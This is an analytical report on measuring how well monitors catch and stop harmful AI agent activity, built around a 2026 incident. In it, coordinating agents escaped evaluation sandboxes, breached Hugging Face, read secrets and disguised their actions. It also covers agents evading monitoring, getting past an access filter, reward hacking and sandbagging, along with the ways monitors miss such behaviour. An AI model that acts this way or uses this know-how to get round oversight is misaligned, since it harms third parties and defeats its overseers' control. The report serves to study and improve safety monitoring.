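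A faster detector might not have shortened this delay by much. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their severity in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of the reconstruction. In this report's terms, those signals were flags, and the alert came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

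The delay mattered because the agents worked so quickly. They took 7,677 of the recorded actions on Saturday 11 July, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, they would have taken nearly a thousand more actions while an alert waited three hours in a queue.

Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from a cloud provider. The two companies' records differ by about seven and a half hours on when the agents had full administrator (root) access there, a small difference compared with the 11-day delay. noze reports that commands were running as root from 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates the first confirmed root access to 11:34. Hugging Face worked partly from logs it had retrieved from the sandbox, which may explain the difference.

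### What outside investigators could confirm

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* supports the order of events during the attack. They found that agents set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July, that the attack on Hugging Face took off on 11 July and that the agents lost access on 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators warn that some of their timestamps are reconstructions and may be slightly off.

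Their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the events after 13 July. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the 19 July alert and the shutdown that followed.

Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended, but they ended a week before OpenAI's responders began stopping any. A fall in harmful activity is therefore weak evidence that a response worked, unless the developer can match the fall to an order to stop runs.

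### OpenAI's new targets

OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's technical report sets two targets for its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts also page staff at any hour, and within 30 minutes of the page, the flag should be ruled false or the activity paused.

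The first target appears to be measured from the time of the flag, so it does not limit how long the monitor takes to detect the activity. A monitor could flag an action six hours late and still meet the target. The second target covers the decision to pause the agent, but not how long the pause takes to reach every copy.

If the second rule had applied on 19 July and the 12:03 alert had counted as a page, staff would have had to order a pause by 12:33. That was five hours before they began stopping runs. It was also 2 hours and 10 minutes before the agents read the secrets, so the pause could have prevented the theft if the shutdown had taken less time than that.

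The rule's effect on 27 June is harder to judge. The scanning was real and unauthorised, so by the definitions used here the flag was a true positive and staff should have paused the run. But they had attributed the activity to a hacking test, and someone in that position could close the alert as false because the agents were there to hack. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that must be escalated, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would help if it makes clear that unauthorised activity is still unacceptable when its source is known.

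OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond. It would not help when a responder answers promptly but makes the wrong decision. These are all targets, and judging them requires knowing the share of real alerts and planted tests in which OpenAI meets each one.

### Would the current monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which did not cover these evaluations in July, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not explain how it reached this conclusion or give the monitor's false-positive rate.

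The claim is plausible on timing alone. The activity that could have triggered the page depends on whether the breach is defined as the first return of internal data, at 04:38 on 11 July, or the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face machine, at 16:07 the same day.

| Activity that could trigger a page | Hours before the first data | Hours before the first command |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 76.5 | 88.0 |
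| First message after the rebuild, 8 July, 16:01 | 60.6 | 72.1 |
| Root access in the rented sandbox, 9 July, 11:34 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Hugging Face credentials posted to the board, 10 July, 09:41 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

By the earlier definition, the credentials appeared too late to give a day's warning, so the monitor would have had to react to something before them. It had plenty of evidence to react to, because in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents openly reason about how to cheat the test and disguise their actions.

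A monitor can also page staff before the breach by raising many false alarms. Suppose a useless monitor pages staff at random, once a day on average. To give at least a day's warning of the first data theft, it would have to page them within 52.5 hours of the agents' return to the internet. The chance of at least one page in that period is 1 − e^(−52.5/24), or about 89%. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the page would have concerned the relevant activity, but a monitor that flagged every hacking test would also satisfy that claim.

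A convincing replay would run the same monitor, at the same threshold, on all the evaluations from that week. According to Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 harmless runs, it would produce 20 false flags. The real rate could be higher, because an honest attempt at a hacking test uses much the same commands as an attack. OpenAI would need to report how many other pages staff would have received in the days before the correct one.

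Replaying the incident could also overstate how well the current monitor detects new attacks. OpenAI writes that its retrospective reviews have become better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and the monitor may have benefited from the same lessons. OpenAI could instead replay the incident with a version of the monitor finalised before it learned of the attack, or test the current version on incidents that nobody used to improve it. The monitor should also receive the records in their original order, with the gaps and faked tool calls they contained at the time, and without anything investigators recovered later.

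For each page sent to staff, the replay should show the time, the activity that triggered it and its severity, since only the most severe alerts page staff around the clock. The credentials appeared on the board on a Friday morning, and an ordinary notification late that day might have waited until Monday.

The last part to test is the human response. A page 24 hours before the breach and a pause 30 minutes later would leave 23.5 hours to finish the shutdown. In July, OpenAI needed up to 36 hours from the alert to block new launches. At that pace, the block could still have come as late as 12 hours after the breach. OpenAI could mix the replayed page with ordinary ones and give them to responders who don't know which is which. Without such a test, the replay would provide little evidence about whether staff would have stopped the attack, because the people on call on 27 June also had a correct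 alert.

### Other incidents of 2026

In other cases, the dates are less precise, so the delay can only be given as a range. Agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June, and this came to light in August, between 32 and 91 days later.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Detection took at most 120 days, the time from 1 April to the disclosure, and may have taken much less.

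OpenAI's incident of 20 September seems to have been detected far sooner. The Press Trust of India reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped the run. OpenAI had reported the incident by 25 September, so the detection delay was at most about five days.

It is too early to conclude that detection improved between April and September. The September cases known within weeks include only those found quickly, because a September incident that takes four months to discover will not come to light until January 2027.

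## What share of harmful actions is stopped in time

Detection delay and margin describe single attempts. To judge a whole system, a developer also needs the interception rate, which is the share of all harmful attempts, monitored or not, that the system stops before the harm occurs. Developers more often publish the catch rate, which is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. Flagging is only one of the steps between an agent's action and its shutdown, so a monitor can flag nine in ten harmful transcripts even if the company stops fewer than half of all attempts.

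### How a 90% catch rate becomes 41%

With offline monitoring, a harmful action is stopped in time only if a monitor reads the run and flags it, a reviewer escalates it, and staff end the workload before the harm occurs. The escalation rate is the share of flagged harmful transcripts that reviewers pass on to staff so they can end the workload. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical harmful attempts through these steps.

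| Step | Share that passes | Attempts remaining | Attempts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 855 | 95 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 80% | 684 | 171 |
| Termination comes before the harm | 60% | 410 | 274 |

**interception rate = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 41%**

At the invented company, whose monitor reads two harmful transcripts a day, about 450 attempts a year would go ahead. Raising the monitor's catch rate to 100% would lift the interception rate to only 46%, while ending every escalated workload in time would lift it to 68%.

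Three of these steps failed in OpenAI's incident. The reasoning monitors did not read the evaluations involved, the on-call staff did not escalate a correct alert on 27 June, and the shutdown on 19 July began only after the agents had read the company's secrets.

Each share counts only the attempts that passed the previous step, so multiplying the shares is correct even if the steps are related, for instance because subtle attacks are hard for both monitors and reviewers to catch. The product is wrong when a developer measures the shares on different kinds of cases. If the developer tests reviewers only on blatant attacks, the measured escalation rate will be too high for the mix of cases the monitor actually sends them.

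An automatic filter between the monitor and the reviewers can lower the interception rate further. If the filter keeps 70% of the harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged, the interception rate in the example falls from 41% to 29%, while the published catch rate stays at 90%.

Monitoring that blocks actions needs only the first two steps. With the same coverage and catch rate, it would stop about 86% of attempts, as long as the blocked agents did not reach the same goal another way.

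### Coverage of traffic and coverage of attacks

The 95% in the example is the share of harmful attempts that the monitor reads. A developer can usually measure only the share of all traffic that the monitor reads. The two shares are equal if harmful attempts are as common in the unread traffic as in the traffic the monitor reads. If they are ten times as common in the unread traffic, a monitor that reads 95% of traffic reads only 66% of the harmful attempts, and the interception rate falls to 28%.

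OpenAI reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic was unmonitored. That figure had this weakness, because the evaluations that OpenAI's reasoning monitors skipped were tests of hacking ability. Agents in those tests were probably far more likely to attack something than agents writing ordinary code. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

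Outside researchers have also estimated how much of OpenAI's traffic its monitors could read. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, ending on 11 August, by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' configuration, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so they did not count the changes OpenAI was then making.

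The share of OpenAI's agent traffic eligible for monitoring varies by type. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. For agent traffic through the Responses API, which lets other software call OpenAI's models, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%. That range covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 and is very uncertain in both directions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* applies the same range to OpenAI's internal agent traffic in general. Cross's narrower description seems more likely to be correct, given the separate figure for Codex.

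If the other three shares in the example stay the same, the interception rate is 32% with 75% coverage and 41% with 94% coverage. Both rates could be too high, because the monitor may not have read all the traffic that was eligible for monitoring.

An agent may also be able to reduce coverage. CNA reports that the exercise found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified the fixes. Coverage measured on ordinary traffic is therefore best treated as an upper limit for an agent trying to interfere with monitoring.

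A monitor's own records cannot be used to find calls that never reached it, so a gap in coverage can easily go unnoticed. During METR's pilot at Anthropic in March, METR researcher David Rein discovered a bug that left subagent calls unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later, according to METR (2026), but the quick fix is little indication of how long the gap had existed. Rein suspected that something like 5 to 20 other basic flaws remained.

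A developer can look for gaps by comparing the monitor's records with a separate count of model calls, such as the logs that track computing costs. It can also send test traffic through each kind of deployment and confirm that the monitor receives it, a check that Charnock and colleagues suggest for outside evaluators.

A single coverage figure can also combine monitors of very different quality. Charnock and colleagues note that running the most capable monitors on everything is very costly, so developers often run cheap ones broadly and keep the stronger ones for riskier activity. Suppose a cheap monitor reads 80% of harmful attempts and flags 60% of those, while a strong one reads another 15% and flags 90% of those. Coverage is 95%, but the monitors together flag only about 62% of all attempts, compared with 86% if the strong monitor read all of that 95%. The size of this gap depends mostly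 on whether the rules for sorting traffic send dangerous runs to the strong monitor.

### Missing pieces of a transcript

A monitor that reads transcripts can miss some of an agent's actions because the transcripts may be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research estimated that roughly 10% of activity was missing from the Hugging Face transcripts. Charnock and colleagues attribute this gap to container resets (restarts of the isolated environments where the agents worked) and to runs that ended early.

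The effect of these gaps on the catch rate depends on whether actions go missing independently or in consecutive runs. If each action has an independent 10% chance of going missing, an attack visible in only one action disappears from the record 10% of the time, and an attack visible in five actions disappears completely about once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But a reset probably removes many consecutive actions together, so an attack that takes five consecutive actions could disappear nearly as often as one that takes a single action.

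Developers should measure coverage by actions as well as by transcripts. A developer that counts a run as monitored when only part of its transcript reached the monitor will overstate how much the monitor could have seen.

### Catching one attempt out of many

Even a low catch rate can reveal that a model is dangerous if the model makes many attempts. METR reports that Rein expected Anthropic's monitoring to catch at least some attacks from a highly misaligned model, probably within a few days or weeks. He thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower.

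If a system has a 20% chance of detecting each attempt at a harmful action, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts, but on average it misses eight of them. This detection rate might be tolerable if each attempt does little damage and staff stop using the model after the first detection, but not if a single attempt could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server.

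The calculation also assumes that each attempt gives the monitor an independent chance of detection. If all ten attempts occur in unmonitored traffic, the chance of detecting any of them is zero. Rein noted that some missed attacks could make larger ones easier later, so early misses may also lower the chance of detecting later attacks.

### Why developers cannot simply count the misses

Harmful transcripts are too rare to measure the miss rate well by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. The invented company's monitor misses 0.2 harmful transcripts a day among nearly 200,000 that it leaves unflagged, or about one in a million. At 15 minutes per transcript, finding one miss would take about 250,000 hours of reading on average, or roughly 125 years of full-time work for one person.

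Reading the transcripts that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. In METR's monitorability experiment, monitors fairly often noticed the misbehaviour but did not rate it as suspicious enough to flag. Reading these transcripts would find some such cases, but not misbehaviour that a monitor rated as entirely innocent, so it gives only a minimum for the number of misses.

Developers therefore rely mostly on cases they already know are harmful. They plant tests, replay past incidents or compare the monitor's flags with staff reports.

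### What a planted test measures

A planted test can measure one step or the whole system, depending on where the testers insert it.

| What the testers do | Shares the test measures |
|---|---|
| Give a finished transcript directly to the monitor | Catch rate |
| Put a finished transcript into the live review system | Catch rate, losses in filters and escalation rate |
| Have an agent perform a harmless imitation of an attack on the company's real systems | Coverage, catch rate, losses in filters, escalation rate and time to termination |

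The live imitation measures the interception rate directly, without multiplication. The testers have to decide beforehand when the harm would have occurred, because a harmless imitation causes none. They also have to hide from the reviewers which cases are tests. If staff stop 41 of 100 imitated attempts in time, the 95% confidence interval for the interception rate runs from about 32% to 51%.

Published results mostly come from the simplest kind of test. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% when testing its monitors on simulated attacks. They add that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow. If the monitors caught 80% of the attacks and those later steps kept half of the ones flagged, people would act on only 40% of the test attacks.

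Charnock and colleagues also describe Anthropic's test of the monitoring it uses while training models. The monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a harder version of the test, around 40% of the hacks scored below the severity threshold, although Anthropic considers that version unrealistically adversarial. The 90% figure is also biased, because the test used only hacks that somebody had already found.

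Charnock and colleagues give no sample sizes for these results, so readers can't tell how precise they are. An 80% result has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92% on 20 transcripts, but about 76% to 83% on 500.

### How much access to reasoning helps

In a more fully documented test, METR gave agents an ordinary task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor. Some side tasks resembled sabotage, such as installing software with a known security flaw. Others were harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. The monitor saw the agent's transcript and the instructions for the ordinary task, but not those for the side task. The average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

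METR used six main tasks and nine side tasks. The 52% and 80% figures are for one agent, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and are averages across several monitor models, so neither is the best monitor's catch rate. They include only runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the transcript.

If the other shares in the worked example stay the same, raising the catch rate from 52% to 80% would raise the interception rate from 24% to 36%. But the gain may not apply to other agents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The effect may have been smaller because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The monitors were also already catching the model often without the summaries.

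The measurements are also uncertain. METR first published catch rates of 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% eight days later, and corrected them again in July 2026 to 52% and 80%. The last correction cut the gain from 58 percentage points to 28. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the 5% threshold falls, and in the worst cases the confidence intervals for individual pairs of agents and monitors were about 50 points wide. The finding that reasoning helped against GPT-5 seems fairly reliable, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

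### No misses in 100 tests

A monitor that catches every planted attack may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is:

**r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

| Tests with no misses | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
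| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A monitor that scores perfectly on 100 tests could therefore still have a miss rate of about 3%. The invented company's monitor reads 730 harmful transcripts a year, so it could miss about 22 of them.

The formula requires independent tests that represent the attacks the monitor will face. One hundred versions of the same attack are closer to one independent test than to 100. METR warns that its confidence intervals do not directly account for the choice of side tasks. If a monitor caught every run of all nine side tasks, and those tasks were a random sample of the kinds of misconduct an agent might attempt, it could still miss up to 28% of those kinds. Repeating the same nine tasks would not reduce the 28%, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually add new kinds of attack before repeating old ones.

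### Replaying real misconduct

Replaying past incidents through a monitor tests it on misconduct that an agent actually committed, so nobody has to guess what misconduct looks like. But only incidents that somebody discovered can be replayed. If the company's existing monitor detected an incident, that monitor will almost certainly detect it again in a replay. The fairest test cases are incidents discovered some other way, such as through a complaint from another company or an unexpected computing bill.

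METR (2025) assembled 10,919 agent transcripts that could support larger replays. They cover 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Some include misbehaviour that researchers had prompted, and others include misbehaviour that arose on its own. Monitors were tested on reward hacking and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. At thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the cases they were looking for. They could read the agent's reasoning where it was available.

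METR found the unprompted cases through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of unusual scores. Misconduct that all three methods missed is either absent from the collection or mislabelled. The catch rate on known cases could therefore be higher than the rate on cases nobody has found.

Replays also tend to cover few separate incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared a message board and copied each other's methods. A monitor that flagged all 700 transcripts would have passed a demanding test, but on only one incident, which is weaker evidence that it works than flagging 700 unrelated incidents.

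### OpenAI's comparison with staff reports

OpenAI took another approach in March 2026, when it reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently. Staff reports are useful because they come from outside the monitor. Missing many of them would have been strong evidence of a problem.

A method called capture-recapture turns this comparison into an estimate of how many cases exist. Ecologists use it to count animals they cannot see. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark. Here the monitor's finds are the marked fish and the staff reports are the new catch:

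**estimated total = monitor's finds × staff reports ÷ cases found by both**

Suppose the monitor finds 40 real cases and staff report 10, all of which the monitor also found. The estimated total is 40 × 10 ÷ 10 = 40, so the monitor appears to have missed none. If the monitor had found only 5 of the 10 cases staff reported, the estimate would be 40 × 10 ÷ 5 = 80, and the monitor would appear to have missed half.

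The method works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that the monitor is as likely to find cases that staff report as cases they do not. This may not hold because, as GovAI objects, staff may notice only obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to find. The table gives a hypothetical example with 100 real cases.

| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
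| Real cases | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Monitor finds | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Staff report | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both find | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The developer would see the same 40, 10 and 10 as before and would again estimate that the monitor missed nothing, even though it missed 60 of the 100 cases. The developer couldn't tell this monitor from a perfect one using these three counts.

If staff mostly report activity in places the monitor does not read, the overlap will be small and the estimated total will instead be too high. Combining the two kinds of report could produce a plausible estimate by accident.

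Ten reports are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the sources are independent, a monitor that catches 10 out of 10 could have a miss rate of up to 26%, by the formula above. There could then be about 54 cases in total, including 14 that the monitor missed. The strength of OpenAI's claim also depends on how many reports employees had made. If there were only three, the monitor could have missed up to 63% of similar cases.

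OpenAI's result is evidence that its monitor was not missing large amounts of obvious misconduct in the traffic it read. The result provides little evidence about subtle misconduct and none about traffic the monitor didn't read. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board. If that agent was part of the unmonitored evaluations, the reasoning monitor had no chance to flag what the team saw.

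A better comparison would use a source that depends on different evidence, such as identity logs, which record how agents use credentials regardless of what appears in a transcript. The two sources still wouldn't be fully independent, because a clumsy attack tends to leave traces in both. A developer can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for different kinds of case, such as stolen credentials and deleted files, and adding them up. Each estimate would be less precise, though, because it would rest on fewer cases.

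### Whether the tests resemble real attacks

Planted tests avoid the need for independent reports, but their results apply to real attacks only if the test attacks look like real ones to the monitor. Test attacks can easily be too obvious. In METR's experiment, agents acted very suspiciously much more often than they disguised the side task well, and some announced in their output that they had a hidden task. METR made no special effort to get the agents to hide their reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch an agent that consistently conceals its actions.

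Other tests are harder than a real attack would be. For example, an agent can count the odd numbers in a list without using any tools, leaving only a number in a file as a trace. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor should catch this. A monitor that misses it may still catch an agent stealing credentials, which requires visible actions. Developers should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of attack as well as the average.

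The measured miss rate can depend heavily on which cases are tested. Claude Code's auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic cases of data theft, while Anthropic found that it missed 17% of real overeager actions. The two groups contain different behaviour, so the gap does not prove that synthetic tests are too easy.

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, November 2026) reports miss rates from under 1% to 23% for one monitor, depending on how the test transcripts were made. In the worked example, a 1% miss rate would give an interception rate of 45%, and a 23% miss rate would give 35%. These interception rates are fairly close because late shutdowns and missed escalations account for most of the losses. For a blocking monitor with 95% coverage, the same miss rates would give interception rates of 94% and 73%, so the choice of test transcripts would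 matter much more.

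## False-positive rate and the rarity of real cases

Harmful transcripts are so rare that even a monitor with a very low false-positive rate can be wrong about almost every transcript it flags. The hypothetical company's monitor flags only one in every thousand harmless transcripts, yet 99% of its flags are false.

Three figures describe these errors, and people often mistake one for another.

| Figure | Calculation | Invented company |
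|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | False flags ÷ harmless transcripts read | 200 ÷ 199,998 ≈ 0.1% |
| Precision | True flags ÷ all flags | 1.8 ÷ 201.8 ≈ 0.9% |
| False flags per day | False-positive rate × harmless transcripts read per day | About 200 |

Precision is the chance that a flag is real, and the number of flags per day determines how many reviewers the company needs. The phrase "false alarm rate" is especially confusing because some writers use it for the false-positive rate (0.1% for this monitor) and others for the share of alarms that are false (99.1%).

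### Calculating precision with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision from the catch rate *c*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *p*, which is the share of transcripts that are harmful:

**precision = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)**

The invented company's base rate is 2 in 200,000, or 10 in a million. Out of a million transcripts, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%.

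The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. Before the monitor reads a transcript, the odds that the transcript is harmful are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, *c* ÷ *f*, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. Although a flag is strong evidence of harm, harmful transcripts are so rare that the odds after a flag are still only about 1 to 111.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Precision at a 90% catch rate |
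|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% removes 180 false flags a day and raises precision about ninefold. Increasing the catch rate from 90% to 100% would raise precision only to 1.0%, but would also prevent 73 misses a year.

Precision can change even if the monitor doesn't. If the company's agents did twice as much harmless work, false flags would double to 400 a day and precision would halve. If the agents instead became ten times as likely to misbehave, precision would rise to 8.3%. A developer's reported precision may therefore rise because its monitor improved or because its agents misbehave more often.

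### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer-security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small site whose computers produce a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day and treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it caught both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it would have to catch every intrusion and flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

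Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises intrusions. He recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions a site expects, not with the huge number of harmless events. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed.

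He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and AI developers don't know theirs either. If the invented company really has 0.2 harmful transcripts a day, its monitor's precision is 0.09%, and if it has 20, the precision is 8.3%. The company would receive about 200 flags a day in the first case and 218 in the second, so it could not tell which case it was in without examining the flags.

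The argument applies to a single flag, and further evidence can change the conclusion. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose the invented company required a second check, with the same error rates as the first, to confirm each flag. If the two checks made mistakes independently, precision would rise to 89%, but the catch rate would fall to 81%.

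Two checks on the same action tend to share mistakes, because a confusing file can mislead both. In Claude Code, the slower second check uses the same model and input as the fast first check, but it still adds a lot of evidence. Based on Anthropic's published error rates, a block by the first check multiplies the odds that an action is overeager by about 11, and a block that the second check confirms multiplies them by about 208. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on only 52 overeager actions.

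### Choosing a threshold

If a monitor produces scores, a developer can lower its false-positive rate by raising the threshold for a flag. The table gives invented results for the company's monitor at five thresholds.

| False-positive rate | Catch rate | False flags a day | Misses a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 10,000 | 7 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 97% | 2,000 | 22 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 200 | 73 | 0.9% |
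| 0.01% | 70% | 20 | 219 | 6.5% |
| 0.001% | 40% | 2 | 438 | 29% |

Plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every curve runs from the point where a monitor flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. A monitor that flags transcripts at random lies on the diagonal between those points, since it flags harmful and harmless transcripts at the same rate.

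Raising the threshold moves a monitor along its curve. Here, lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% removes 90% of the false flags but triples the misses. If the other shares from the previous section stayed the same, the interception rate would fall from 41% to 32%. Only a better monitor, with a higher curve, could remove those false flags without missing more attacks.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. This can mislead developers, because most of the area comes from false-positive rates far too high to use. *CertClaim* (2026) tests methods for checking whether a coding service runs the model it claims to. In one of its comparisons, the method with the largest area (0.80) caught 36% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while another with an area of 0.73 caught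 59%. The samples were small, but the ranking by area can differ from the ranking at a usable false-positive rate.

A developer needs to set the threshold by measuring how many harmless transcripts it flags, because the score alone is not a reliable guide, even if it is meant to be a probability. For one pairing of monitor and agent in METR's experiment, the threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs was 0.12, so the monitor flagged runs it scored as 88% likely to be innocent. It still missed a run in which the agent wrote a secret phrase into its notes, searched for the phrase and then wrote it again, because the monitor gave that run a score of only 0.03.

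### When two catch rates are comparable

Comparing monitors' catch rates is fair only if the monitors have the same false-positive rate, score the same unit and run on the same harmless traffic.

METR's fixed false-positive rate of 5% meets the first condition, but it would be unusable at the invented company, where it would produce 10,000 false flags a day. At METR's 80% catch rate, about one flag in 6,250 would be real. The monitor that performs best at a 5% false-positive rate may not perform best at 0.1%, because ROC curves can cross. METR's sample was too small to test this, since one false flag in 120 innocent runs is already a rate of 0.8%.

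Another fair way to compare monitors is to have each one flag the same share of all runs, which matches how a team with limited time works. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses this method to test how well monitors catch agents that wrongly claim to have finished their task. When each monitor flagged 10% of runs, a simple classifier based partly on word frequencies caught 72% of the false claims, while the best AI judge caught 13%, close to the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

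Half of that classifier's flags were correct, but the share could be different elsewhere. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim and that the classifier's false-positive rate was about 5%. With the same error rates and the invented company's base rate, only about one flag in 7,500 would be correct.

Comparing an old version of a monitor with a new one requires the same care. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that changes made after testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cut the monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. The changes mostly gave the monitor more context, which could well have improved its judgement. But the post gives no new false-positive rate, so readers can't rule out that the monitor now blocks more of everything. Its result that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted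 dangerous commands (89%) has the same limitation.

How much the false-positive rate differs between calls and episodes depends on how strongly flags cluster within episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents under pressure to leak information. At a nominal rate of 5% of calls, the probe flagged 59% of episodes, compared with about 69% if flags were independent. Clustering therefore reduced the episode rate only a little, and a threshold suitable for sending single calls to a reviewer would be far too low for stopping whole agents. A much stricter threshold flagged 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but caught only 21% of leaking calls, down from 82%.

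The choice of harmless traffic may make the largest difference to the measured false-positive rate. Axelsson noticed that one large test of intrusion detectors varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the ordinary traffic. The detectors' catch rates fell sharply on new attacks, while their false-positive rates hardly changed. He suspected this was because the test included no new kinds of harmless traffic. An AI developer could make the same mistake by setting a monitor's threshold on routine coding and then applying it to model training.

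BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in an outside stress test, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.2% of low-risk actions and 34.8% of high-risk ones, which is 23 and 87 times Anthropic's figure of 0.4%. The test used deliberately ambiguous permissions, so its harmless actions were much closer to the limit of what was allowed than an employee's ordinary work. The summary is secondhand and is better read as a reason to test borderline cases separately than as a correction of Anthropic's figure.

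### Work that looks dangerous by design

Authorised hacking tests are the hardest case because the harmless runs also contain attacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In the other 112 runs, the agents' hacking stayed within the exercise.

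About 8% of the runs here contained a real case, compared with 0.001% of transcripts at the invented company. A monitor with METR's 80% catch rate and 5% false-positive rate would flag eight harmful runs and about six harmless ones, so most of its flags would be correct. But a 5% false-positive rate is hard to reach on this kind of work.

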